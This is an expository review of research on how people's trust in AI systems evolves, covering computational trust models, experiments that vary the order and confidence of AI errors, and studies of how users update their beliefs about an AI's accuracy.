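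The name of the largest group is misleading, because a person can belong to it without following the Bayesian benchmark. Anyone whose trust is fairly high and easy to predict qualifies, including someone who gives nearly the same rating every time. The group's average starting values were α = 232 and β = 128. With its average weights, a first failure would lower trust only from 0.644 to 0.640. These averages may not describe any one person, but at least some members of the group must have barely responded to the detector's performance.

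The types behaved differently too. Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. Disbelievers found threats about as well as the others but steered worse, probably because checking took time, so distrust had a drawback even with a mediocre detector.

Chung and Yang also predicted each person's type from seven traits, such as neuroticism and expectations of automation, with 70% accuracy. Assigning everyone to the Bayesian decision maker type would have been about as accurate, because 70% of the participants were of that type. The prediction was useful mainly because it identified some of the rarer types.

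Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) used a different task and different measures in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* and found two types of participant. They analysed data from 138 people who watched a simulated self-driving car pass through ten intersections, braking late at some of them. The 102 "confident" participants began with more trust and lost it more slowly after late braking than the 36 "skeptical" ones. Fitting a separate model to each group reduced the squared prediction error by about 30%, whereas splitting people by age, gender or driving style helped little or not at all.

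Some of that gain was almost guaranteed, because Liu and colleagues formed the groups from the same trust ratings they then predicted. The grouping also used ratings from before and after the car's mistakes, so a new user who had not yet seen a mistake would be harder to classify. The number of types seems to depend on the task and the method, but all three datasets suggest that a single curve for the average user fits many people poorly.

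### Hidden states of trust

The models so far treat trust as a number that people can report. A hidden Markov model instead assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe, and infers the states from behaviour. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built one with three states and three parts:

1. The chance of starting in each state depends on the person's background and the first task.
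2. The chance of moving to another state depends on the current state, the current task, and what happened on the previous task.
3. The chance of accepting the AI's output depends on the state, the current task, and what happened on the previous task.

"What happened" has four possible values, since the person either accepted or rejected an output that was either right or wrong. The model can therefore represent some of the differences Yang and colleagues found between failures.

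Models of this kind can also produce recency effects. Suppose, as an invented example, that users have either high or low trust. After a right output, 95% of high-trust users keep high trust and 20% of low-trust users move to it. After a wrong output, 70% of high-trust users keep high trust and 10% of low-trust users move to it. If 60% of users start with high trust, 49% have it after a success followed by a failure, compared with about 55% after a failure followed by a success.

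Li and colleagues collected data from 245 participants who judged whether each of 20 people had an income above $50,000. Participants saw an AI's prediction without an explanation and learned the right answer after each decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than five other models, including one in which people weigh the expected gains and losses of accepting each output. Removing the previous outcome from the model worsened its predictions more than removing the task details did.

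In the fitted model, trust appeared more stable when mistakes have serious consequences. People were also less likely to move to a lower trust state after a correct output than after a wrong one, whether or not they had accepted the output. People in the high-trust state who had accepted the previous output were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if it had been correct.

People in the low state who had accepted an output were 19 percentage points more likely to stay in that state when the output had been right than when it had been wrong. This is hard to explain if the states represent trust. Li and colleagues never asked participants about trust, and they labelled the states low, medium and high by how often people in them accepted the AI's output. Participants also gave only one answer per task, after seeing the prediction, so "accepting" included cases where they agreed with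 the AI without relying on it. The model is therefore better evidence about agreement with an AI than about trust in it.

A model that infers trust from a user's agreement with an AI could confuse trust with self-confidence. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) modeled the two as separate hidden states, each either high or low, and fitted their model to data from 340 participants.

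### Adding explanations to the models

In Teso and Kersting's experiment, the students' opinion of the system depended on its explanations even when its predictions were identical. A model whose only input is whether each output was right or wrong cannot account for this, because it must predict the same trust for the same sequence of right and wrong outputs.

These models also lack the input they need when the user does not find out whether an output was right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply without immediate feedback, and Guo and Yang's has the same limitation. In practice, users often learn the correct answer late or never. The explanation may then be the only new evidence they have about the system's quality.

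Liu and colleagues' model comes closest to including one. It has the form:

next trust = A × current trust + B × (visibility, display, pedestrians, reliability)

Here A is a fixed number and B is a set of fixed numbers, one for each of the four inputs. If A is between 0 and 1, the influence of older experiences fades and the model predicts recency. The "display" input records whether the screen marked the objects that the car had detected and showed their predicted movements. This gives a passenger some information about what the car is responding to, much as a highlighted region of an image does. But each participant had the same type of display throughout, so the data cannot show how trust responds when explanations change during a session. Liu and colleagues report how well the whole model predicted trust, but not how much the display contributed.

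A more fundamental approach would be to derive trust from the user's beliefs about the system. *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust* (Zahedi, 2023) proposes a formal theory of this kind, which defines how trust evolves and when a person will rely on the system. Explanations would fit naturally into such a theory because they change the user's mental model even when the output is what she expected. Tang and colleagues' model of dialogues does take the system's arguments as input, but it uses the user's own report of how much she trusts each argument instead of predicting it.

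The Beta model could also account for explanations if its weights depended on them. For the user at Beta(6, 4), a failure with a weight of 3 lowers trust to 0.46. If a sensible explanation halved that weight, her trust would fall only to 0.52. A correct output with an absurd explanation might add to β instead of α. To estimate such weights, researchers would need trust ratings from sessions in which the quality of the explanations varied independently of whether the outputs were correct. Li and colleagues list explanations among the inputs they hope to add to their own model.

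## Experiments that change only the order of the AI's errors

The belief-adjustment model predicts that users who see a system's errors early will end up trusting it more than those who see them late, while the Beta model predicts no difference. Researchers can test these predictions by showing people the same outputs in different orders.

Four studies have come close to varying only the order of errors, using systems that explained their outputs or let users correct them. None found the recency effect that the belief-adjustment model predicts. Two found signs that early errors do lasting damage, and one found that order made no difference to trust. The largest found a small effect on behaviour and none on what people reported.

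### Early errors and users who can spot them

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. Each photograph came with a name and a map highlighting the regions that supported the identification. The researchers presented the names and maps as the work of an image classifier, but an entomologist on the team had prepared them. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

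Fifty-five participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and 56 knew little or nothing about the subject. Both groups had to judge for themselves whether each name was right, using the highlighted regions if they did not recognise the animal. After every five images, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

The order made no significant difference to the novices because they could not recognise most of the errors. They overestimated the system's accuracy either way. Among the experienced participants, those who saw the wrong names first had much lower average trust. Their trust started low and rose only slightly, while the other group's started high and fell substantially. Nourani, King and Ragan conclude that experts adjust their trust after a good first impression but stay distrustful after a bad one.

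The trust ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose a user follows the Bayesian benchmark exactly, starting from an estimate of 0.70 that she counts as ten trials. Her estimates at the eight points where participants rated their trust would be:

| Images seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right names first | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
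| Wrong names first | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

This user has no order bias, and her estimate ends at 0.52 in both orders. But her average estimate is far lower when the wrong names come first. Between the first and last ratings, her estimate falls by 0.28 if the correct names come first and rises by only 0.05 if the wrong names do. Both of the study's main results could therefore appear even if first impressions have no lasting effect.

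Measurements from the end of the session are more informative but mixed. The difference between the two orders on the final trust questionnaire narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). However, the experienced participants' final estimates of the system's accuracy did depend on the order, which the benchmark cannot explain.

Their comments also suggest that some of them kept distrusting the system because of its early errors. Of the 27 experienced participants who saw the wrong names first, 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout, five said their trust had fallen even though the system had improved, and only eight said their trust had risen. One noticed that the outputs got much better but had already found the early mistakes "too scandalous". A lasting effect on experts is therefore plausible, but it is probably smaller than the average ratings imply.

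### Strengths or weaknesses first

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, gave users more freedom. They asked 110 students to use 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff had followed nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Students searched the videos by building queries from an action, an object and a location. For each query, a real AI model sorted the videos into matches and non-matches, and students could watch any video to check the results.

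Four rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. The remaining rule, always in the middle of the list, tested whether students were paying attention. One group started with the rules the model handled well, and the other with those it often got wrong. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer, the activities the model had detected in those segments, and its confidence in each part of those activities.

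Students who started with the model's weaknesses misjudged fewer rules, and the order accounted for about 6% of the variance in errors. But they formed a less accurate mental model of the system. They underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at, and they were less confident in those estimates.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra errors in the strengths-first group to over-reliance, arguing that after a good start, students accepted outputs they should have checked. This explanation is reasonable, but the study did not measure how often students accepted wrong outputs. The strengths-first group also reached the rules that needed the most checking at the end of the task, when they may have been tired. The reported error rate covers all the rules together, so we cannot tell from it whether the extra errors came from over-reliance or fatigue.

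Estimates of the model's weaknesses did not depend on the order, perhaps partly because many of its mistakes were hard to find. When the model missed an activity, the video went into the list of non-matches, which was usually the longer one. A student would have had to watch many of those videos to find the mistake.

The explanations neither reduced errors nor removed the effect of order. To test the students' mental models, the researchers showed them 12 pairs of a query and a video frame and asked whether the AI would count each pair as a match. Students who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who had not (guessing would give 50%). But the explanations made students more confident in these predictions, especially those who had seen the AI's weaknesses first.

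Students with explanations also made fewer queries per rule. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), a later article on the same experiment, suggests that explanations may have let them work more efficiently, since their error rate was no higher. The extra confidence may also have led them to stop checking sooner.

### Users who correct the system

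Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they could correct it. The researchers had expected the chance to make corrections to increase trust, particularly if the system then improved.

They had 153 people review three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone saw 18 wrong results among the 90, but the accuracy in the three rounds followed one of three patterns:

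- 70%, 80%, 90%
- 80%, 80%, 80%
- 90%, 80%, 70%

About half the participants only marked each result as right or wrong. The others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The corrections had no effect on what they saw next.

Participants who corrected the system's mistakes trusted it less at the end and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy had risen. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes more time and effort than approving a correct result, which makes mistakes easier to remember. Participants may also have found correcting them a nuisance.

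The order of the errors had no detectable effect on final trust, even though people noticed that the accuracy had changed. When asked how the system had changed, those who saw it improve gave much more positive answers than those who saw it decline, and the pattern of accuracy accounted for about 40% of the variance in these answers.

The two groups differed in what they did and in what they believed about updates, so either difference could have lowered trust. The follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), tested the two separately, using four groups and a constant accuracy of 80%. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure, but people who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse.

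The follow-up's abstract also reports that corrections lowered trust, but the study's analysis of 107 participants found no significant effect on trust. The follow-up reused data from the 2020 study for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication. The evidence that correcting boxes lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the original experiment.

### Correcting words instead of boxes

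The same paper describes two experiments in which some users corrected something closer to a reason. A text classifier decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks, and its explanation listed the five words that had contributed most. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the classification and rated the words, and a third also chose and ranked five words of their own. The first experiment had 144 online workers as participants, and the second had 94 computer science students.

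Correcting the explanations had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy in either experiment. Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how people see the task. A box around a tree is wrong, so fixing it feels like cleaning up after the system. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them may feel like teaching the system to think as they do.

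They did not test this directly, and the tasks differed in other ways. They point out that the words gave some insight into how the classifier worked, while a box around a face is closer to being part of the output. All these experiments also required participants to give feedback. People who choose when to correct a system might react differently.

The follow-up experiments also found that perceived accuracy can drift while the system's actual accuracy stays constant. Participants thought that the face detector was getting worse and that the text classifier was getting better, the latter even when the researchers balanced the order of the passages across participants. A rise or fall in one group's ratings therefore need not be a response to the system's performance. Experiments on order need a comparison group that sees a system with constant accuracy, and neither the insect study nor the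 kitchen study had one.

### A larger test with blurred faces

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. The task imitated a learning loop like CAIPI, in which users correct a system's explanations. Every image contained one heavily blurred face, so the system was always right that a face was present. Its explanation was a box around the supposed face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

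In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The box was right on 24 of them. Depending on the participant, its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. Half the images were easy and half were hard, according to a pilot study.

The researchers measured agreement by how much of the system's box the participant's final box covered, from 0 to 1. On the wrong boxes, average agreement was:

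| Accuracy of the boxes | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 80% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 60% throughout | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 80%, then 40% | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Half of the wrong boxes each covered a quarter of the correct area, so someone who moved every wrong box exactly onto the face would still score about 0.125. On easy images, all three groups scored close to this. On hard images, they stayed nearer to the system's wrong boxes, but less so when most of the errors had come early.

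Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early errors make people less willing to rely on the system. But 12 of the 16 wrong boxes came in the first half when accuracy rose, and in the second half when it fell. The group with falling accuracy therefore saw most of the errors after a run of mostly correct boxes, when they had good reason to trust the system. The Beta model would predict the same difference, even though order has no lasting effect in that model.

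The order made almost no difference to how people rated the system afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, average ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were 3.06 when accuracy rose, 3.11 when it stayed constant and 3.13 when it fell. Given the spread of the answers, the true difference in ratings between rising and falling accuracy is unlikely to be more than about a third of a point. People's corrections were also nearly equal in quality, with boxes that covered 75% to 76% of the correct area on average.

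### After an announced update

The second experiment had two rounds and avoided the problem of timing by making the last round the same for everyone. In the first round, 354 people saw boxes that were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The researchers then told them the model was being updated with users' feedback and made them wait five seconds. The last round had 40 images in a fixed order, with 60% of the boxes right.

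The first round had no significant effect on agreement in the second. Average agreement was 0.63 for people who had started with the least accurate boxes, 0.62 for the middle group and 0.61 for those who had started with the most accurate. Final trust ratings were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34, in the same order. The quality of corrections to wrong boxes differed between groups by only one or two percentage points, which Pesenti and colleagues say could be noise.

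People may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. If so, telling users about an update would keep them from judging the new version by the old one's record. But every group heard about an update, so the experiment can't show whether people would have adapted just as quickly without the announcement.

This experiment also changed more than the order of the errors, because the three groups saw boxes that were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time over both rounds. Users who judged the system by its whole record should have rated it higher in the 70% group, but the ratings hardly differed. Either people rated only the updated model or the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect the difference.

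Pesenti and colleagues call the two rounds separate sessions, but only a questionnaire and the short wait came between them. The result may not hold for someone who returns to a system after a week.

### A single error, early or late

Several other studies varied when a single error appeared in advice or classifications, without varying the explanations. They help show why the timing of measurement matters.

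In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake. In the Beta model, too, a failure does less damage after many successes. However, a significant drop in reliance after an early error and a non-significant drop after a late one do not prove that the two drops differ.

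In *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang report two experiments on the same question. According to Nourani and colleagues' summary, early errors reduced reliance, while late errors reduced it only temporarily.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people review a classifier's results for 14 images, either as military operators looking for threats or as moderators protecting children on social media. The classifier made either no mistakes or one, which came on the first image, the last image or one in between. Participants rated their trust once, at the end. Freel and colleagues conclude that timing and severity both affect trust, and they warn that designers could exploit recency by making a sequence end well.

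In that design, people whose classifier failed on the last image rated the classifier without seeing any further outputs. If trust recovers as quickly as Kahr and colleagues found, that rating may reflect a temporary drop. An experiment can therefore find a recency effect even if the late error would soon have stopped affecting trust. To find out whether order has a lasting effect, researchers need to show both groups more outputs before measuring their trust.

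### Why the results conflict

The table compares the four main studies, with Pesenti and colleagues' two experiments on separate rows.

| Task | How the system's performance changed | Who chose the cases | Could users correct the system? | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect images | All right, then all wrong, or the reverse | Researchers | No | Lower average trust and different accuracy estimates among experts |
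| Kitchen videos | Strengths, then weaknesses, or the reverse | Users | No | Fewer task errors and lower estimates of strengths when weaknesses came first |
| Faces in three rounds | 70% to 90%, or the reverse | Researchers | About half could | None detected on trust |
| Blurred faces in one round | 40% to 80%, or the reverse | Researchers | Yes | Small effect on agreement with wrong boxes on hard images, none on ratings |
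| Blurred faces before and after an update | 40%, 60% or 80%, then 60% for everyone | Researchers | Yes | None on agreement or ratings |

Pesenti and colleagues point out that the kitchen study let participants choose what to inspect, unlike the usual learning loop. This difference cannot explain the whole conflict, because the insect study used a fixed set of images and still found differences among experts. Free choice could still strengthen an order effect, because a user who forms a bad impression may stop looking at the evidence that would correct it. In the kitchen study, students who started with the weaknesses reported using the explanations less, but the order had no effect on how many queries they made.

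They also note that users in the kitchen study could not correct the model. Honeycutt and colleagues' first experiment best tests whether this matters, because it varied both the order of the errors and whether users could make corrections. It found no effect of order on trust, and the loss of trust from making corrections did not depend on the order. Being unable to correct a system is therefore not enough to produce an order effect. But each combination of conditions had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

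Task difficulty explains more of the pattern. Users have to recognise errors before the order of those errors can affect them, which would account for the insect novices' results. For order to change behaviour, users probably also need to be unsure of the answer themselves. Someone who can see a face has no reason to leave the system's box on a tree, whatever she thinks of the system. Pesenti and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they varied difficulty for the same people and found an effect only on hard images. But difficulty does not explain why order affected the insect experts' judgements of the system and not those of Honeycutt and colleagues' participants, since both groups could recognise errors.

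Small studies can miss real effects, and when they do find an effect, they tend to overestimate it. The kitchen study had 26 to 29 people in each combination of order and explanations. It tested many outcomes, and the evidence that its main order effects were not due to chance was only moderate. Pesenti and colleagues had about 120 people for each order, so a small sample is unlikely to explain their nearly equal trust ratings. The differences among the insect experts were too large to dismiss as chance.

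Order may also affect what people do more than what they report. Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment fits this explanation because agreement changed slightly while ratings did not, but the insect study does not fit because its effects appeared in people's reports. The timing of a measurement seems to matter more than whether it captures behavior or self-report. Average trust during a session will differ between orders even for an unbiased user. Reliance on wrong outputs will also differ if one group sees most of them after a run of correct ones.

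The simplest explanation is perhaps the size of the change in accuracy. Insect experts could see 21 wrong names in a row before a right one. In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment, the worst opening round still had 21 right results out of 30. Early errors may need to be very frequent before users decide that a system is useless and stop updating their opinion. None of the four studies tested this by comparing mild and extreme changes on the same task.

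### Limits of the designs

The model in Pesenti and colleagues' study was fictitious. The researchers placed the boxes in advance, so nothing a participant did could change later ones. In a real learning loop, a user's corrections affect which errors disappear. She might gain trust when an error she corrected stops appearing, or lose it when the error returns, but these experiments could not produce either experience. In the instructions for the first experiment, the researchers also asked people to evaluate the model and did not tell them that it would learn from their corrections.

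The errors had no cause that users could discover. A real system may fail on faces in profile, for example, and a user who notices this can rely on the system for other faces. The order of the errors could affect how quickly users find such a pattern. Of the four studies, only the kitchen study used a real model with its own strengths and weaknesses, and its participants were poor at predicting what the model would do.

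The studies also differ in whether the AI's answer or its explanation was wrong. In the insect study, the names were sometimes wrong but the highlighted regions were always sensible. In Pesenti and colleagues' study, the output was always right and only the explanation could be wrong. An early wrong answer may damage trust more than an early wrong explanation, but we can't tell by comparing these studies because they differ in so many other ways.

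All four studies relied on participants to decide which outputs were wrong. This is realistic, since users often have nobody to tell them, but two participants with the same history could have noticed different errors. The studies are therefore an imperfect test of the mathematical models, which take the true sequence of successes and failures as input.

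## Experiments that record users' beliefs after every answer

In most of the experiments on order, the researchers measured trust only a few times, and participants had to spot the errors themselves. Asking people what they believe after every answer shows more closely how quickly they learn. Dhuliawala and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues did this and also revealed the right answer each time. Ventura and colleagues asked after every case but never revealed the right answers. Neither did Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, an experiment on AI advice about people's ages. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here the hidden method behind the advice.

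| Experiment | What participants saw with each output | Did they learn the right answer? | What they reported each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | A confidence score | Yes | A bet on whether the AI was right |
| Biswas and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | The chance that the AI's next answer would be right |
| Ventura and colleagues | Two scores and a map of important pixels | No | Their trust in the output and its likely accuracy |
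| Kovach and colleagues | Nothing, though half received accuracy figures | No | The chance that a person was over 21 |

### Learning what a confidence score means

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave each participant 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions were about invented facts, because people in an earlier version with real questions had looked up the answers to win more money. This left participants with little besides the confidence score to judge the answers by. After each bet, they learned whether the AI was right and won or lost their stake.

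For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time. Its confidence scores ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Someone who knew these ranges would accept every answer with a score of at least 45%, reject the rest, and judge about 91% of the answers correctly. The 39 people in the control group judged 89% correctly overall and 92% in the last 20 questions. In a session of a few minutes, they had learned to use the score about as well as anyone could.

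Another group of 30 people saw ten normal items, then five wrong answers in a row, each with a confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal items. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly. The 78% seems to include the five misleading answers, which almost anyone would have misjudged. In the last 20 items, they judged 90% correctly, so the errors did much less lasting harm to their judgement than the overall figure suggests.

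### Recovery after confident errors

Their bets did not recover in the same way. Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the experiment with one, three, seven and nine confidently wrong answers. The change in bets shown in the table comes from comparing each person's bets before and after the errors. The value before each arrow covers the period up to item 40, and the value after it covers the last 20 items.

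| Confidently wrong answers | Change in average bet (cents) | Average bet (cents) | Correct judgements | Later earnings per item (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 → 6.8 | 92% → 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 → 6.4 | 87% → 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 84% → 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 → 5.3 | 86% → 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 → 5.5 | 80% → 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 → 5.8 | 72% → 84% | 2.9 |

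After five or more errors, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones but hardly raised their bets. Bets fell no further with more than five errors, but earnings did, mainly because people who had seen seven or nine errors were worse at judging answers for some time afterwards. The drop after a single error was not statistically significant, but that group had only 27 people, so a small effect remains possible. Most groups had about 30 people, so the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be chance.

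Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a few confident errors damage trust for a long time. The bets fit that description, but they don't show that people overreacted. About a quarter of the normal items had a confidence of 70% or more, and the AI was right on all of them. After the five errors, a typical participant would have seen two or three right answers and five wrong ones at that level of confidence. By the end of the session, they would have seen about 14 right and five wrong, or 74% right, compared with about 16 right and none wrong in the control group. Anyone who gave every item equal weight should therefore still have been more cautious at item 60 than someone in the control group.

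A participant who suspected that the system's errors were temporary could reasonably have regained trust faster, since every confident answer in the last 45 items was right. But nobody told participants that anything had been repaired, so they could not know whether the errors would return.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested underconfidence by showing 40 people five correct answers with confidence of only 10% to 40%. These answers lowered participants' bets too, but by less than confident wrong answers did. The researchers cautiously compare this with evidence that people are lenient towards others who underrate themselves.

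A simpler explanation is that confident errors gave people a reason to doubt a much larger share of later answers. More than half of the normal answers had a confidence above 55%, a range in which the AI had always been right, while only about a fifth had a confidence below 45%, where it had always been wrong. Underconfidence still reduced later earnings to 4.2 cents per item, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

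The bets recovered slowly after a run of errors, while trust in Kahr and colleagues' legal experiment soon returned after a single early or late mistake. The number of errors may explain the difference. One error had no clear effect in the betting experiment either, and a run of errors is stronger evidence of a real fault than an isolated one. Pareek et al. (2024), who studied ways to repair trust, report that better accuracy often fails to restore trust fully and can help only if users are able to notice the improvement.

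In an earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated jail times for 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or more abstract. People trusted and relied on the accurate AI more. Each person saw the same level of accuracy and type of explanation throughout, so the experiment is better evidence of how trust differs between good and bad systems than of how trust responds when one system changes. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, sums up the legal studies as evidence that accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of errors all shape trust.

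Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried to predict each bet from what had happened before it. A model that used only the current confidence score was wrong by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.2-cent error from always guessing the same amount. Adding a summary of the person's history reduced the error to 2.0 cents, and a neural network that processed the whole sequence reached 1.8. They take this as evidence that history is essential for predicting trust. But much of the gain may come from differences in how cautious people are, regardless of what the AI does, because the most useful part of the history was the person's average bet so far.

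### How fast beliefs move

A bet depends on both what someone believes and how much risk they like to take. Biswas and colleagues asked participants for their beliefs directly, which let them compare those beliefs with the Bayesian benchmark. Each of the 240 participants completed ten trials of each of three tasks, in random task order, for 7,200 trials in all. The AI was right on three of the ten sentences in a grammar check, six of the ten trips in a travel-planning task, and nine of the ten questions about pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer by themselves or hand the task to the AI.

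The researchers used hypothetical questions to find S, the number of trials that a person's initial estimate counts as. Before each task, participants gave their current estimate, then what it would be if the next answer turned out right and if it turned out wrong. Someone who answers 70, 73 and 64 has an S of about 10.

People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. The ratio was 0.52 for the 3,430 belief changes where the hypothetical answers passed the strictest checks. With looser checks, which kept up to 6,560 changes, it was between 0.47 and 0.49.

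Suppose a user starts the grammar task at 70, with an S of 10. After three right answers and seven wrong ones, the benchmark estimate is 50. If she moves half as far as the benchmark after each answer, she ends at 60. The AI's accuracy was 30%, so her estimate is 30 points too high, but an ideal learner with the same starting belief would still be 20 points too high. Two-thirds of her error therefore comes from a firm, mistaken starting belief and a short session, and the other third from slow updating.

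"Half as far" is relative to a benchmark that comes from people's own forecasts of how they would react to one answer, so the finding is that people changed their minds less than they said they would. If they overestimated how much a single mistake would sway them, they would fall short of the benchmark without being slow learners in any other sense. On the first trial, a user who moves half as far as someone with an S of 10 behaves exactly like someone with an S of 21.

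Users' beliefs about the AI had only a moderate effect on their decisions to delegate to it. In a model that also included self-confidence, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of handing the next task to the AI by about a fifth, while self-confidence 10 points higher lowered those odds by about a seventh.

Starting beliefs also varied a good deal between people. Initial estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. At the measured speed of updating, ten trials would often be too few to remove a difference that large.

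### Beliefs that do not move at all

An average of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that people often don't move at all and respond fully when they do. In August 2026, the same researchers reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* to distinguish between these possibilities. They found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change from one trial to the next, and 76.4% changed by less than five points.

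The ratio to the benchmark was 0.49 across all trials in this analysis. Excluding the sequences that looked flat throughout raised it to 0.68. Among the reports that changed, it was 0.95.

It is tempting to conclude that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. The researchers warn against this, because they selected the reports by the very thing they were measuring. A simple case shows how misleading the selection can be. Suppose the benchmark falls by 5 points on every trial, while a user's real belief falls by only 2.5. She gives her answers in multiples of five, so her report stays still on one trial and drops by 5 on the next:

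| Trial | Benchmark | Her real belief | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 65 | 67.5 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | 55 | 62.5 | 65 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Over all four trials, her report falls half as far as the benchmark. On the two trials where her report moves, it falls exactly as far as the benchmark, so looking only at those trials makes her seem like a perfect Bayesian.

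Rounding could explain many of the unchanged reports, since the correct change is often tiny. A user with an S of 10 and an estimate of 80 should raise the estimate by only one point after a right answer on the tenth trial. Boredom could also explain some of them, since participants rated the AI, their own ability and two statements about trust after every trial, for a total of 120 ratings in a session. Participants changed about 37% of their reports in the first three trials of a task and about 29% to 33% after that.

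Users were more likely to revise their estimates of the AI's accuracy when an outcome surprised them. For a user who estimated 80%, the odds of a revision were about twice as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. Users who revised moved their estimates roughly a fifth of the way toward 0% after a wrong answer or 100% after a right one, so a mistake would lower an estimate of 70% to about 57%.

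Some people never changed their reported estimate of the AI's accuracy in the 30 trials. Their estimates were off by 29.5 points at both the beginning and end of a task, so they had not simply started with the right number. Everyone else's error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The people who never changed their reports had seen results no less surprising than the others had. They may have learned nothing, or learned something and not bothered to move the slider. Their choices could help settle this, because someone who has lost faith in an AI without reporting it should hand it fewer tasks. The researchers left a joint model of beliefs and choices to future work.

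The researchers also tried to sort the sequences by the rule that best described them. "No change" fitted 35.5% of the 656 sequences they could classify, and the next most common rule gave different weights to good and bad news. These labels are unreliable, and ten trials are too few to show how a particular person learns. When the researchers simulated people who followed each rule, their method correctly identified 60% of the "no change" simulations and 40% of the good-and-bad-news ones, and it did far worse with most other rules.

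### Carry-over from one task to another

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether losing trust in an AI on one type of question also lowers trust on another. In their experiment, 62 people answered a mixture of trivia and maths questions, each labelled by type, and the AI's confidently wrong answers were all on one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Trust therefore also fell on the type with no confidently wrong answers, by more than half as much.

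Biswas and colleagues found a carry-over between their tasks of 3 to 4 points for every 10 points of belief. Part of this may be optimism, since an optimistic person will give high numbers for every task. The higher figure comes from a simpler analysis that doesn't remove such differences between people.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence that experience itself carried over, because a participant's optimism could not influence which task came first. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task predicted the participant's starting belief on the next one. Once the researchers accounted for the participant's own final belief, actual accuracy added nothing to the prediction. This is consistent with the AI's record affecting later expectations only through the user's beliefs about it.

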